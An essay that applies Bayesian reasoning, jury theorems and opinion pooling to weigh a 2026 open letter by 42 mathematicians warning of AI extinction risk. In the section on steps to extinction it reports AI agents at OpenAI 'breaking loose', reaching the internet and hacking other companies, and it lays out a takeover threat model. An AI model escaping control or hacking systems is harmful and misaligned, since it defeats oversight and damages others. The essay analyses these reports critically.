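An older theory deals with yes-or-no opinions, which resemble signatures more closely. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. It assumes that every juror has the same better-than-even chance of reaching the correct verdict, and that the jurors' votes are independent of one another once the truth is fixed. If these conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, a majority of 41 about 90 per cent, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

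On this theory, 542 mathematicians would be close to infallible even if each was only slightly better than a coin toss, provided their judgments were independent. Dietrich and List (2004) point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this condition would require a new independent item of evidence for every additional juror. Real jurors all consider the same evidence, and it may mislead them. For example, the wind might have blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime.

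In Dietrich and List's model, the truth influences the evidence, and the evidence influences the votes. The jurors are independent once the evidence is fixed, and each is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the majority becomes certain to agree with the ideal interpretation, but the probability that the majority is right approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, which is usually less than 1. In earlier models, some jurors follow opinion leaders, which mostly slows the approach to certainty that the majority is right without preventing it.

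An illustrative calculation shows how few signatures it can take to reach the limit. Suppose the mathematicians' shared evidence has a 60 per cent chance of supporting the target claim if the claim is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false, and each mathematician has an 80 per cent chance of interpreting the evidence correctly. One signature raises a reader's credence from 20 to 30 per cent. If three people consider the evidence and all sign, credence reaches 42 per cent. If five do so, it reaches 43 per cent, and it stays there even with ten million signatories. A reader who wrongly treated the first five signatures as independent would reach 80 per cent.

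The extra signatories have some value because they make it less likely that the group has misread its evidence. If five hundred more mathematicians confirmed that AI systems have become very good at mathematics, that might remove any remaining doubt about it. But it would not make it less likely that progress in mathematics is a poor guide to the risk of extinction.

*Jury theorems*, a later review, concludes that the idea of infallible large groups is wrong in almost all real applications and is not even a useful approximation. This seems right for open letters, whose signatories usually have even more in common than jurors do.

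### When agreement should raise everyone's confidence

But people who agree should sometimes become more confident than any of them was alone. Easwaran and colleagues take an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97 per cent confident in the dose she has calculated for a patient. An equally qualified colleague works it out independently and is 96 per cent confident in the same dose. If the doctor averaged the two figures, she would become slightly less confident on learning that her colleague agreed with her, which makes no sense.

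They propose multiplying the odds instead. The doctor's odds are about 32 to 1 and her colleague's are 24 to 1, so the combined odds are about 770 to 1, a credence of more than 99.8 per cent. They call this effect synergy. The odds rise by a smaller factor when people are less sure: two friends who are each 60 per cent confident that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay should both move to about 69 per cent.

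The simple rule takes 50 per cent as the neutral point, so it treats any lower credence as evidence against a claim. This would be a mistake for a claim that people thought unlikely to begin with. Suppose two researchers both started with a credence of 20 per cent in the target claim, examined different evidence, and each arrived at 40 per cent. The simple rule would combine these into 31 per cent, although both had found evidence in favour. Easwaran and colleagues correct for this by using the shared starting point as the neutral one. Each researcher's odds rose from 1/4 to 2/3, a factor of 8/3. Applying both factors to the original odds gives 1/4 × 8/3 × 8/3 = 16/9, or a credence of 64 per cent.

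This works only if the evidence is separate. If the researchers had read the same reports and interpreted them the same way, the right answer would have been 40 per cent. Pettigrew and Weisberg explain in *Updating on the evidence of others* that, for opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. If both people have the same evidence, the rule counts it twice.

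Conferring causes a similar problem. Suppose the two friends discuss Montevideo, both move to 69 per cent, and then tell a third person who was 80 per cent confident. If she multiplies all the odds, she reaches 95 per cent, whereas the friends' original opinions would have taken her to 90. Each friend's opinion now includes the other's, so she has counted each original opinion twice.

The target claim concerns the size of a risk, which adds a further complication. Easwaran and colleagues discuss a coin that is either fair or has a two-thirds chance of landing heads. Two people with separate evidence about the coin each put the chance of heads at 60 per cent. They should combine their opinions about whether the coin is fair, which gives a chance of heads of about 62 per cent. Combining their opinions about heads directly would give 69 per cent, but they both know that the chance cannot exceed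 67 per cent.

The same applies to extinction. In the earlier example, the probability of extinction was 15 per cent if the target claim is true and 1 per cent if it is false. A researcher who is 40 per cent confident in the target claim would therefore put the probability of extinction at 6.6 per cent. If two such researchers have separate evidence, they should raise their confidence in the target claim to 64 per cent, and their estimate of extinction to about 10 per cent. Their agreement justifies a higher estimate than either of them gave, but never one above 15 per cent.

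Mathematicians may be used to an unusually favourable case. When several of them check a proof, they share the same evidence, but it settles the question for anyone who reads it correctly. Easwaran and colleagues make this point with the example of friends splitting a restaurant bill. The friends all see the same total, but their agreement is still powerful evidence because each could have made a separate arithmetic mistake. If 42 mathematicians independently checked a proof and agreed it was correct, an outsider could be almost certain of the theorem. The same 42 people could interpret the available evidence about AI correctly and still be wrong about the risk, because that evidence does not settle the question.

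### The people who did not sign

The calculations so far have used only the people who signed. When Green announced the letter, he did not say how many Fellows the organisers had asked. There also seems to be no public count of the mathematicians in the Royal Society who met the condition about AI companies, so readers cannot tell whether 42 is nearly all of them or a small minority.

On Condorcet's assumptions, knowing how many people refused to sign could greatly change how much evidence the signatures provide. Easwaran and colleagues show that if all jurors are equally reliable, only the margin between the two sides matters. If each juror is right 80 per cent of the time, a unanimous jury of ten provides exactly as much evidence as a jury that splits 1,010 to 1,000. Similarly, 42 signatures represent a margin of 42 if nobody refused, or a margin of 2 if 40 people refused because they thought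 the claim was false.

The next table shows how much the number of Fellows asked to sign could matter. In it, each Fellow signs with probability 0.6 if the target claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. A signature therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a failure to sign has a ratio of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. To allow for dependence, the calculation squares the geometric mean of the ratios for all the Fellows asked, which counts the whole group as two independent opinions. The reader again starts with a probability of 20 per cent, and all the numbers are illustrative.

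| Fellows asked | Share who signed | Combined likelihood ratio | Reader's credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 100% | 4.0 | 50% |
| 60 | 70% | 1.9 | 32% |
| 94 | 45% | 1.0 | 20% |
| 200 | 21% | 0.55 | 12% |

The same 42 signatures can therefore raise the reader's credence to 50 per cent, leave it unchanged or lower it to 12 per cent. If the organisers asked 200 people who would readily have signed had they been worried, the most informative fact about the letter would be that 158 of them did not sign.

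But people have many reasons for not signing. Some never answer such requests, some dislike open letters, and some may share the concern but not want the society to declare an emergency. Tao supports the letter but could not sign it. If Fellows were only half as willing to sign, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.15, a missing signature would have a ratio of about 0.82 and count for much less. The letter would then be neutral if the organisers had asked about 190 people rather than 94. A reader needs to know how many people the organisers asked and how willing those people generally are to sign things.

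It also matters whom the organisers chose to ask. If they wrote only to colleagues they already knew were alarmed, they could have obtained 42 signatures from 42 requests whether the target claim was true or false, so even a perfect response rate would be very weak evidence.

The later endorsements are even harder to interpret because anyone in the profession could add their name through a public form. If, for example, 20,000 mathematicians saw the invitation and 3 per cent of them would have signed even if the target claim were false, the organisers would have collected 600 names anyway. A large profession can supply a long list of names for many different opinions. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reports that in early June more than 150 professors, over three times as many as the 42 Fellows, backed the Leiden Declaration, which warned governments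 not to "believe the hype" about AI systems' mathematical abilities.

The two statements don't directly contradict each other. The Leiden Declaration came before most of the progress that the Fellows described in September, and someone could reasonably have signed both. But each list includes only people who agreed with the statement, so we can learn almost nothing about what mathematicians as a whole believe by comparing the totals. Surveying every eligible Fellow for a probability, and reporting how many declined to answer, would be much more informative than collecting several hundred more signatures.

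## What the mathematicians could observe for themselves

When Ben Green announced the Royal Society letter, he wrote that mathematicians, perhaps more than other scientists, "can see independently, and very clearly" that people should be very worried about the speed of AI development. He was answering readers who suspect hype, so by "independently" he presumably meant without relying on AI companies.

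Green's sentence combines an observation with a judgement. Mathematicians can see that AI systems are getting better at mathematics, but whether anyone should be very worried depends on what those systems do next, which mathematicians cannot predict any better than other people.

### The steps from mathematics to extinction

An argument that starts from progress in mathematics and ends with an estimate like Hubinger's needs at least five steps:

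1. The ability of AI systems in research mathematics is rising very fast.
2. The rise extends to other abilities, such as hacking and engineering.
3. Systems with those abilities act against human intentions.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. The result is human extinction.

Each of the five steps has a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence. The figure of about 10 per cent is a further claim, because someone could accept that every step is possible and still think the total far too high or too low.

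People who expect extinction divide the argument in a similar way. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. It first argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, noting that AI systems for playing Go spent little or no time at the level of the top professionals before far surpassing them. It then argues that superintelligent systems will very probably pursue goals, that these will very probably be the wrong goals, and that building such systems would be lethally dangerous. Mathematicians' observations in their own subject bear mainly on the first claim, that progress will not stop at the human level.

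### The results of 2026

Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that the leading models struggled with arithmetic three years ago and nearly matched the best high-school students in mathematics competitions last year. In the spring of 2026, the best public models began to prove minor theorems that working mathematicians could use, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Three much larger results followed before the letter of 16 September.

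In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a set number of points in the plane, and he conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician, called the problem "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry, as quoted in Understanding AI. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026).

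In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the model Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that move every point of a space according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches the space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. Mathematicians can confirm a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (July 2026) noted that this one is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

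OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came on 8 September. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The night before, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had released a result on the related Euler equations. In a later post, *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (2026), Buckmaster recalls writing in a statement that night that mathematics had reached a "Deep Blue–Kasparov" moment, a reference to the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

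In the passage Luckhurst quotes, the letter's signatories describe a shorter and steeper rise, from the level of a strong student to solving open research problems in three months. That puts the start in mid-June, and a test from that month fits their description fairly well. In the First Proof project, mathematicians pose ten questions from their own unpublished research. Kolda, one of the contributors, explains in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that these would normally need at least a graduate student with specialised knowledge. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade a second batch of answers. Together, four AI systems passed seven of the ten problems, according to Johnson in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

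Other evidence fits the three-month period less well. The unit distance result came in May, before the period began. At a meeting in 2025, mathematicians eventually found ten questions that OpenAI's o4-mini could not answer, but one participant, Yang Hui He, already thought the model was doing the work of "a very, very good graduate student", and more, Scientific American reported. Yet The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reported in March that language models still struggled with research-level questions. The starting level therefore depends on the model chosen and whose impression is trusted, and the signatories' account probably makes the change look more sudden than it was. The first step of the argument still holds, because going from unreliable arithmetic to the Navier–Stokes problem in three years is very fast on any account.

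### What a specialist can judge

A newspaper reader who learns that AI has solved an eighty-year-old problem cannot tell whether hundreds of people had tried to solve it or nobody had bothered. A strong undergraduate could check the Jacobian counterexample, for instance, but judging what it implies about AI requires knowing how hard algebraists had worked on the conjecture and why a computer could not simply have tried every candidate.

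Specialists can also recognise when a result isn't new. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* points out that language models tend to turn up forgotten work, which an outsider could mistake for a discovery. The article adds that olympiad problems are not research questions, and that none of the earlier successes came from a controlled experiment. First Proof avoided both olympiad problems and forgotten results by using research questions whose answers nobody had published.

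Mathematicians do not accept every announcement, either. In the *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, mathematicians protest a Caltech event where participants prompt AI models to solve open problems. They complain that they have to verify AI companies' results without pay and "sometimes discredit entirely" what the companies have claimed. Their acceptance of a result is informative because they might have rejected it.

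Any one signatory may have seen little of this first-hand. A number theorist who reads that AI has solved a problem about fluids will usually trust colleagues who work on fluids, or the software that checked the proof. This knowledge is second-hand, although a number theorist has a good idea of which colleagues to trust and how far to trust a computer check. Most signatories could directly observe how the public models perform on their own problems. Since none of them had significant involvement with AI companies, they presumably had little access to the unreleased models that produced some of the most striking results.

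The companies also choose most of what mathematicians see. Suppose one company tries its model on 1,000 open problems and solves five, while another tries five and solves them all. If both announce only their successes, the two records look the same, and a mathematician could verify all ten proofs without learning which model is better. First Proof is valuable partly because mathematicians chose the questions and graded the failures as well as the successes.

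Outside experts can learn some facts only from the developer. In September nine mathematicians, including Gowers and Martin Hairer, formed an advisory group on mathematics and AI called AGMAI. It is advising OpenAI on how to release many significant results that the company's staff "report have been produced by their internal model". The quotation rightly attributes this claim to the staff, because the members can assess the mathematics but depend on OpenAI to learn how much people helped the model and how often it failed. But Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members receive no money and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

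Mathematicians likewise cannot tell from the Navier–Stokes proof how OpenAI arrived at the method. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, who is at Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but if Buckmaster is right, it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI's model can do without a human lead.

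### Beyond mathematics

On whether AI's ability in mathematics carries over to other tasks, the signatories have roughly the same first-hand evidence as anyone else who uses a chatbot for programming or writing. Some of their colleagues doubted that it does. The Leiden Declaration, which mathematicians issued in June, complained that AI publicity can "misleadingly use specific mathematical tasks as metrics" for general reasoning, The Star reported. A computer can check a formal proof automatically, so a company can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming give such a clear signal, which is a good reason for caution. Deep Blue is a precedent for ability that doesn't carry over, since it beat Kasparov but could do almost nothing except play chess.

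Today's language models are much less specialised than Deep Blue. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the anniversary of the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recall that AI agents became able to automate hours of software work in 2025 and that by March 2026 Anthropic had found "nation-state-level hacking ability" in its Mythos model. This makes the second step fairly plausible, at least for work on computers. But mathematicians learned about Mythos by reading, like everyone else, and much of the original information came from its developer.

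The argument also depends on the rise continuing, which nobody has observed. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog six days after Green's, remarks that no mathematician can predict where the field will be in two years, "or even three months". Mathematicians may be able to measure the rise very accurately and still have no idea how long it will last.

In September, the best evidence that AI systems act against human intentions was a series of incidents. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that agents began "breaking loose" inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. They add that OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and that in August it turned out to be much worse than the first announcements had implied. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known in June what its agents had done in May. Yudkowsky and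 Nate Soares, who wrote the book together, have both argued for years that AI will kill everyone, so their choice of incidents is hardly neutral. But they link to investigations by outside bodies, which a mathematician could read.

Whether people would fail to stop such systems is largely a question about companies and governments. Mathematicians have a little experience with this, though most of it came after the letter. According to *Statements* (2026), from the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), the advisory group began its first recommendations by saying that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 files of AI-generated mathematics anyway. This is an example of a company disregarding outside experts whose advice it had sought, although the association is a fierce critic of OpenAI, and ignoring advice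 about publishing theorems is very different from ignoring a dangerous system.

Nobody has first-hand knowledge of human extinction. A mathematician can read scenarios and look for gaps in them, as can anyone with the patience.

A mathematician could check even less of the basis for the figure itself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's estimate, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", and objects that no data support the number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that there is no established field with a record of predicting such events. A signatory could have checked the 10 per cent only by repeating the reasoning behind it, since it was not based on a measurement.

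### How far one step can move the total

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives the first step a probability of 0.6, the rise extending to other abilities 0.8, systems acting against human intentions 0.6, people failing to stop them 0.5, and extinction resulting 0.5. The last four multiply to 0.12, so the total is 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.072, or about 7 per cent.

If the mathematicians convince the reader that AI's progress in their subject is real, the first probability rises to 0.95 and the total rises to 0.95 × 0.12 = 0.114, or about 11 per cent. Even this very strong evidence multiplies the total by less than 1.6, because the reader already thought the first step more likely than not. Certainty about that step would raise the total only to 12 per cent.

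The next table gives the total for other starting points.

| Probability of the first step | Total if the other steps multiply to 0.01 | Total if they multiply to 0.12 | Total if they multiply to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 3.6% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 7.2% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 10.8% | 45% |
| 0.95 | 0.95% | 11.4% | 47.5% |

Someone who had dismissed AI's mathematical ability as hype and given it a probability of 0.3 should more than triple their risk estimate if they move to 0.95, while someone who had followed the results all summer and was already at 0.9 should barely change theirs. But the estimates in the table vary mostly between columns, and the mathematicians' observations don't help a reader choose which column to use.

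In the main example the total happens to cross 10 per cent, the threshold in the target claim, but this matters little. If the other steps multiplied to 0.09 instead of 0.12, no evidence about mathematics could bring the total to 10 per cent.

The calculation assumes that evidence about the first step doesn't change the probabilities of the others. That may be wrong, and the total could then be too low or too high. Faster progress gives people less time to notice a problem and respond. By Kovalenko's account, the signatories argued along these lines when they warned against waiting until the consequences are obvious. If faster progress also raises the probability that people fail to stop a dangerous system from 0.5 to 0.6, the total reaches about 14 per cent. But a reader might conclude that AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics because proofs are unusually easy to check. If that lowers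 the probability that the rise extends to other abilities from 0.8 to 0.5, and nothing else changes, the total falls back to its starting value of about 7 per cent.

The five steps also describe only one route to disaster. Kovalenko's digest mentions biological and chemical agents and autonomous weapons, which people could use deliberately with the help of an obedient AI. That route skips the step in which systems act against human intentions, so a full estimate would have to add its probability to the product.

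### Pace and number

There is a good case for treating the letter as new evidence about the pace of progress. Many of its readers could not tell a historic proof from a publicity stunt. The 42 signatories could, and they vouched that the progress is real when they were free to disagree. The case is weaker for readers who already knew the results, since OpenAI had announced the Navier–Stokes proof eight days earlier and Green himself described the mathematicians' worries as "widely reported". For these readers, the signatures mostly confirm that specialists were as impressed as news coverage had suggested.

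There is also a good case that the letter is no evidence about the number. The signatories would have seen the same proofs whether the other steps multiply to 0.12 or to 0.012, and in the second case the total after their letter would be about 1 per cent. People who accept the same facts about pace hold very different views of the danger. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. In *Letter to young mathematicians*, Slijepcevic (2026), a professor in Zagreb who also runs a company, sees the changes in mathematics as "creative destruction" and a major opportunity, though he considers many of his colleagues' concerns real.

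These readings conflict less than they seem to. Evidence about pace can raise a reader's total, as in the example, without helping to decide whether the right total is 1 per cent or 30. The second reading omits the signatories' concern for "humanity and civilisation", which they expressed as well as reporting what they had seen. Some of them may have examined the later steps and found them convincing, which would be a different kind of evidence, but readers cannot tell from a joint letter how each of them did so. A month later, Gowers described his own attempt in detail in a piece he wrote alone.

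### Gowers reads the arguments

Until recently Gowers worried more about climate change than about AI. He knew that many intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI extinction risk than about the climate. He admits that part of him was avoiding the subject because he feared the moral responsibilities it might bring, much as he had once avoided reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that it turned people into vegetarians. An invitation from Jacob Tsimerman to join the panel of his new safety institute prompted Gowers to think harder about the risk.

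In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation about it with Yudkowsky, which was never published. His main argument then was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now classes his old objections as "layer-1 arguments", the ones that come to mind first and that people who have studied the question have standard replies to. Those replies have their own rejoinders, and so on. His old argument disputes the third step, and proofs about fluids and polynomials have no bearing on that step.

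Gowers says his reading includes a paper by Andrew Critch and Tsimerman that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone and gives example scenarios for each class. When he began his first draft, he writes, he had been "too lazy" to read anything detailed about the Hugging Face incident, one of the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, and so had missed some of its more disturbing aspects. At a conference dinner, Jessica Wang, another mathematician who has turned to AI safety, gave him Soares and Yudkowsky's book. He finished it within 24 hours and thought it was better than the reviews had led him to expect. He then discarded his draft and wrote a new post that is largely a reaction to the book.

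He says that he is no expert, that the post repeats many of the book's arguments, and that even the ideas he reached on his own are probably standard. He no longer accepts his earlier reasons for dismissing the risk, but he hasn't decided how large it is. He hopes to nudge readers towards taking the problem seriously, but describes himself as "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position.

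Gowers's change of mind adds some evidence because he might not have changed it. He had defended the opposite view to one of the book's authors, and he had personal reasons to prefer that view. Suppose that a sceptic like him, after reading the case for danger, has a 0.7 probability of coming to take it seriously if the target claim is true and a 0.5 probability if it is false. His post then has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, which would move a reader who gave the claim a 20 per cent probability to about 26 per cent. The 0.5 is high because a well-written book can persuade an intelligent newcomer of something false, especially one who does not know which facts it leaves out.

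Almost everything else in his assessment comes from other people, mostly people who were already alarmed. Tsimerman invited him and co-wrote the paper, and a colleague working on AI safety gave him the book. He had read some unfavourable reviews, so he did not hear only one side. But if Soares and Yudkowsky overlooked a good objection, Gowers would have had to find it elsewhere or think of it himself. A reader who already knows the book should therefore count only his vetting of its arguments as new evidence.

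Gowers's post also mentions a 30 per cent chance of extinction within five years, as something he might come to believe. He asks whether he could then look his young grandson in the face if he were not making a big effort to reduce the risk. A journalist collecting mathematicians' estimates could easily mistake the figure for Gowers's own estimate, but he took it from people whose views he was only beginning to examine.

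## Endorsers without a financial stake and the suspicion of hype

The 42 mathematicians state that they have no significant involvement with AI companies. This removes one reason to distrust them, but it doesn't show where they got their opinions.

### Having no stake and having new evidence

A person has independence of interest if they gain nothing when other people believe what they say. They have independence of evidence, discussed earlier, if they reached their opinion in a way that could have stopped them from agreeing with a mistaken source. A person can have either kind without the other.

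On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the guest Nathalie Maréchal complained that the US senator Bernie Sanders had accepted the case for doom "hook, line, and sinker". Sanders doesn't sell AI models. If Maréchal is right about how he formed his view, he is a reflector with no financial stake, and his warnings add no evidence to the ones he heard. By contrast, a researcher at one AI company who tests a rival's model and finds it dangerous has an obvious stake but also new evidence.

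The two kinds of independence can conflict. The people who know most about unreleased AI systems mostly work for the companies that built them, so a strict rule against involvement tends to exclude the people who have seen the most. The rule excluded Tao, for instance. Gowers (2026) describes a milder connection in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*. He has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group, gets some models a few days before their release and uses the paid versions for free, but OpenAI has never paid him. He mentions this in the hope, "perhaps naive", that readers won't dismiss his opinions because of it.

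### Undercutting defeaters

Suppose a wall looks red, and then you notice that a red lamp is shining on it. You can no longer rely on how the wall looks, though it may still be red. Philosophers, following John Pollock, call the lamp an undercutting defeater. A photograph of the same wall looking white in daylight would be a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think the wall isn't red. With testimony, an undercutting defeater is a reason to think that a source's statement is a poor guide to the truth, and a rebutting defeater is a reason to think the statement is false.

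The objection that AI companies warn of extinction to promote themselves is an undercutting defeater. If it is correct, the companies would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, so the likelihood ratio of a warning is 1. The reader's credence should then return to its level before the warning, and no lower, unless companies are for some reason more likely to warn of extinction when the risk is small. Someone who concludes from the hype argument alone that the risk is negligible has mistaken it for a rebutting defeater, which would be evidence that the risk is low.

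### The case against the industry's warnings

The science writer Philip Ball made the case at length in October in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had set off a political panic when the claims were old. Nick Bostrom had warned of the danger in a 2014 book, and Stephen Hawking had warned of it regularly. Journalists hardly asked where Coxon and Hubinger got their views, because they assumed the people who make a technology know best. When Geoffrey Hinton said on the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter was too stunned to question him.

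Ball thinks that the industry has trained the public to react like this. It has been able to set the terms of debate because people grew up with stories about intelligent machines, and because politicians and critics have little practice challenging scientists and technologists. The companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us cannot understand, and the supposed danger of AI is taken as further proof of their brilliance. They also present technical progress almost as a law of nature. Ball therefore objects to the framing of the debate more than to any particular probability.

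He quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She seems to be objecting to the habit of treating people in the industry as the natural authorities on it, whether they are enthusiastic or terrified. In May she described the companies' alarms as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In a preprint, Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start because John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label that would appeal to the funders of their 1956 summer project.

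Richard Seymour made the commercial argument most bluntly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published the same day as the mathematicians' letter. He reads the insiders' talk of extinction as a boast, a way of telling investors that nothing matters more than what these companies are building and that no sum is too large to spend on it.

These critics make at least three claims. The first is that the companies exaggerate on purpose. The second, which Ball also suggests, is that people in the industry have come to believe their own myth. This is harder to answer, because evidence that the warnings are sincere doesn't count against it. The third is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. That may well be true, but it is no reason to doubt the target claim, since AI companies could be exploiting workers now and also running a 10 per cent risk of killing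 everyone.

The history Ball gives also fits poorly with his argument. Bostrom is a philosopher and Hawking was a physicist, and neither made his name by selling AI. The industry may have spread the story and profited from it, but does not seem to have invented it.

### The reception of the 2023 statement

Much of this argument took place three years earlier. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word sentence urging the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, among them Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called it a "coming out" for some industry leaders. He said people wrongly believed only a handful of researchers were worried, when many had expressed concern in private.

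Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* collected the replies. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and listed harms that AI was already causing. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the signatories were bluffing and compared them to people who shout "hold me back!" But he also told the magazine that most of them meant well, which suggests that even he did not think the hype was entirely deliberate. Hendrycks likened the signatories to the atomic scientists who warned about the weapons they had made.

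The 2023 statement was easy to dismiss because Altman and Scott signed it. A sceptic could point to these executives and ignore the academics who also signed, although an executive's motives are no evidence of a professor's. The organisers of the 2026 letter seem to have learned from this, since they excluded even sympathetic colleagues with ties to the industry. Critics therefore can't cite a signatory's industry ties to dismiss the 42 Fellows as salesmen.

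### A model of trust in the source

In *Bayesian Epistemology*, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann treat both the truth of a witness's report and the witness's reliability as unknown. In their model, an unreliable witness's report doesn't depend on the truth. The same approach shows how much the suspicion of hype should matter and what an outsider can do about it.

Suppose that a reliable developer would warn of a high risk with probability 0.6 if the target claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, while an unreliable one would do so with probability 0.5 either way. A reader starts with a credence of 20 per cent in the target claim and thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the developer is reliable. The probability of the warning is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 if the claim is true, and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.8, so the warning raises the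 reader's credence to about 31 per cent. The table gives the result for other levels of trust. All the numbers here and in the table are illustrative.

| Trust that the developer is reliable | Probability of the warning if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's credence after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 1.2 | 24% |
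| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 3.2 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 60% |

A successful undercutting defeater moves the reader up the table, towards lower trust. If critics convinced the reader that the warning was pure promotion, the reader's trust would fall to 0 and their credence would return to 20 per cent.

An outsider's testimony can move the reader down the table. Suppose someone who knows the developer's work and has no stake in the company testifies that the developer is careful and honest about risk, and this raises the reader's trust from 0.5 to 0.8. The warning now has a ratio of about 3.2 and raises the reader's probability to about 45 per cent. The outsider has given no opinion about AI and extinction, but the testimony matters because it changes how much the reader should learn from the developer's warning. If the developer had never issued a warning,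 the same testimony would have left the reader's probability at 20 per cent.

The model also explains why an alarming claim makes people suspicious of whoever makes it. A reader who starts with 20 per cent credence in the target claim would expect a reliable developer to issue the warning with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. Hearing the warning therefore lowers the reader's trust in the developer from 0.5 to about 0.29, even as it raises their credence in the claim to 31 per cent. A reader can reasonably come away from an interview like Hinton's both more worried about AI and less sure of the speaker. If the outsider testifies after the warning instead of before it, trust in the developer recovers to about 0.62 and the reader's credence in the claim still ends up at 45 per cent.

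### Would a promoter say this?

Defenders of the warnings reply that companies don't usually advertise by saying their product may kill customers. This reply concerns the model's figure of 0.5 for the probability that an unreliable developer would issue the warning anyway. If the true figure is 0.1, because the warning is bad for business, then even a reader whose trust starts at 0.5 should move to about 47 per cent. The same reader should move only to about 27 per cent if the figure is 0.9, because fear attracts investors.

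Both figures have some merit. Warnings do invite restrictions. Two days before Seymour's article, Futrelle (2026) concluded in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that people should be afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively. Few companies would want their advertising to lead to that conclusion. But calling an AI system dangerous implies that it is powerful, whereas calling a medicine dangerous implies only that it is a bad medicine. A company could calculate that investors' excitement is worth more to it than new regulations would cost.

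The September warnings also may not have come from "the companies" at all. Hubinger gave a personal estimate, and Coxon accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Commercial promotion does not easily explain a resignation like Coxon's. Hinton also gave up a position, leaving Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers.

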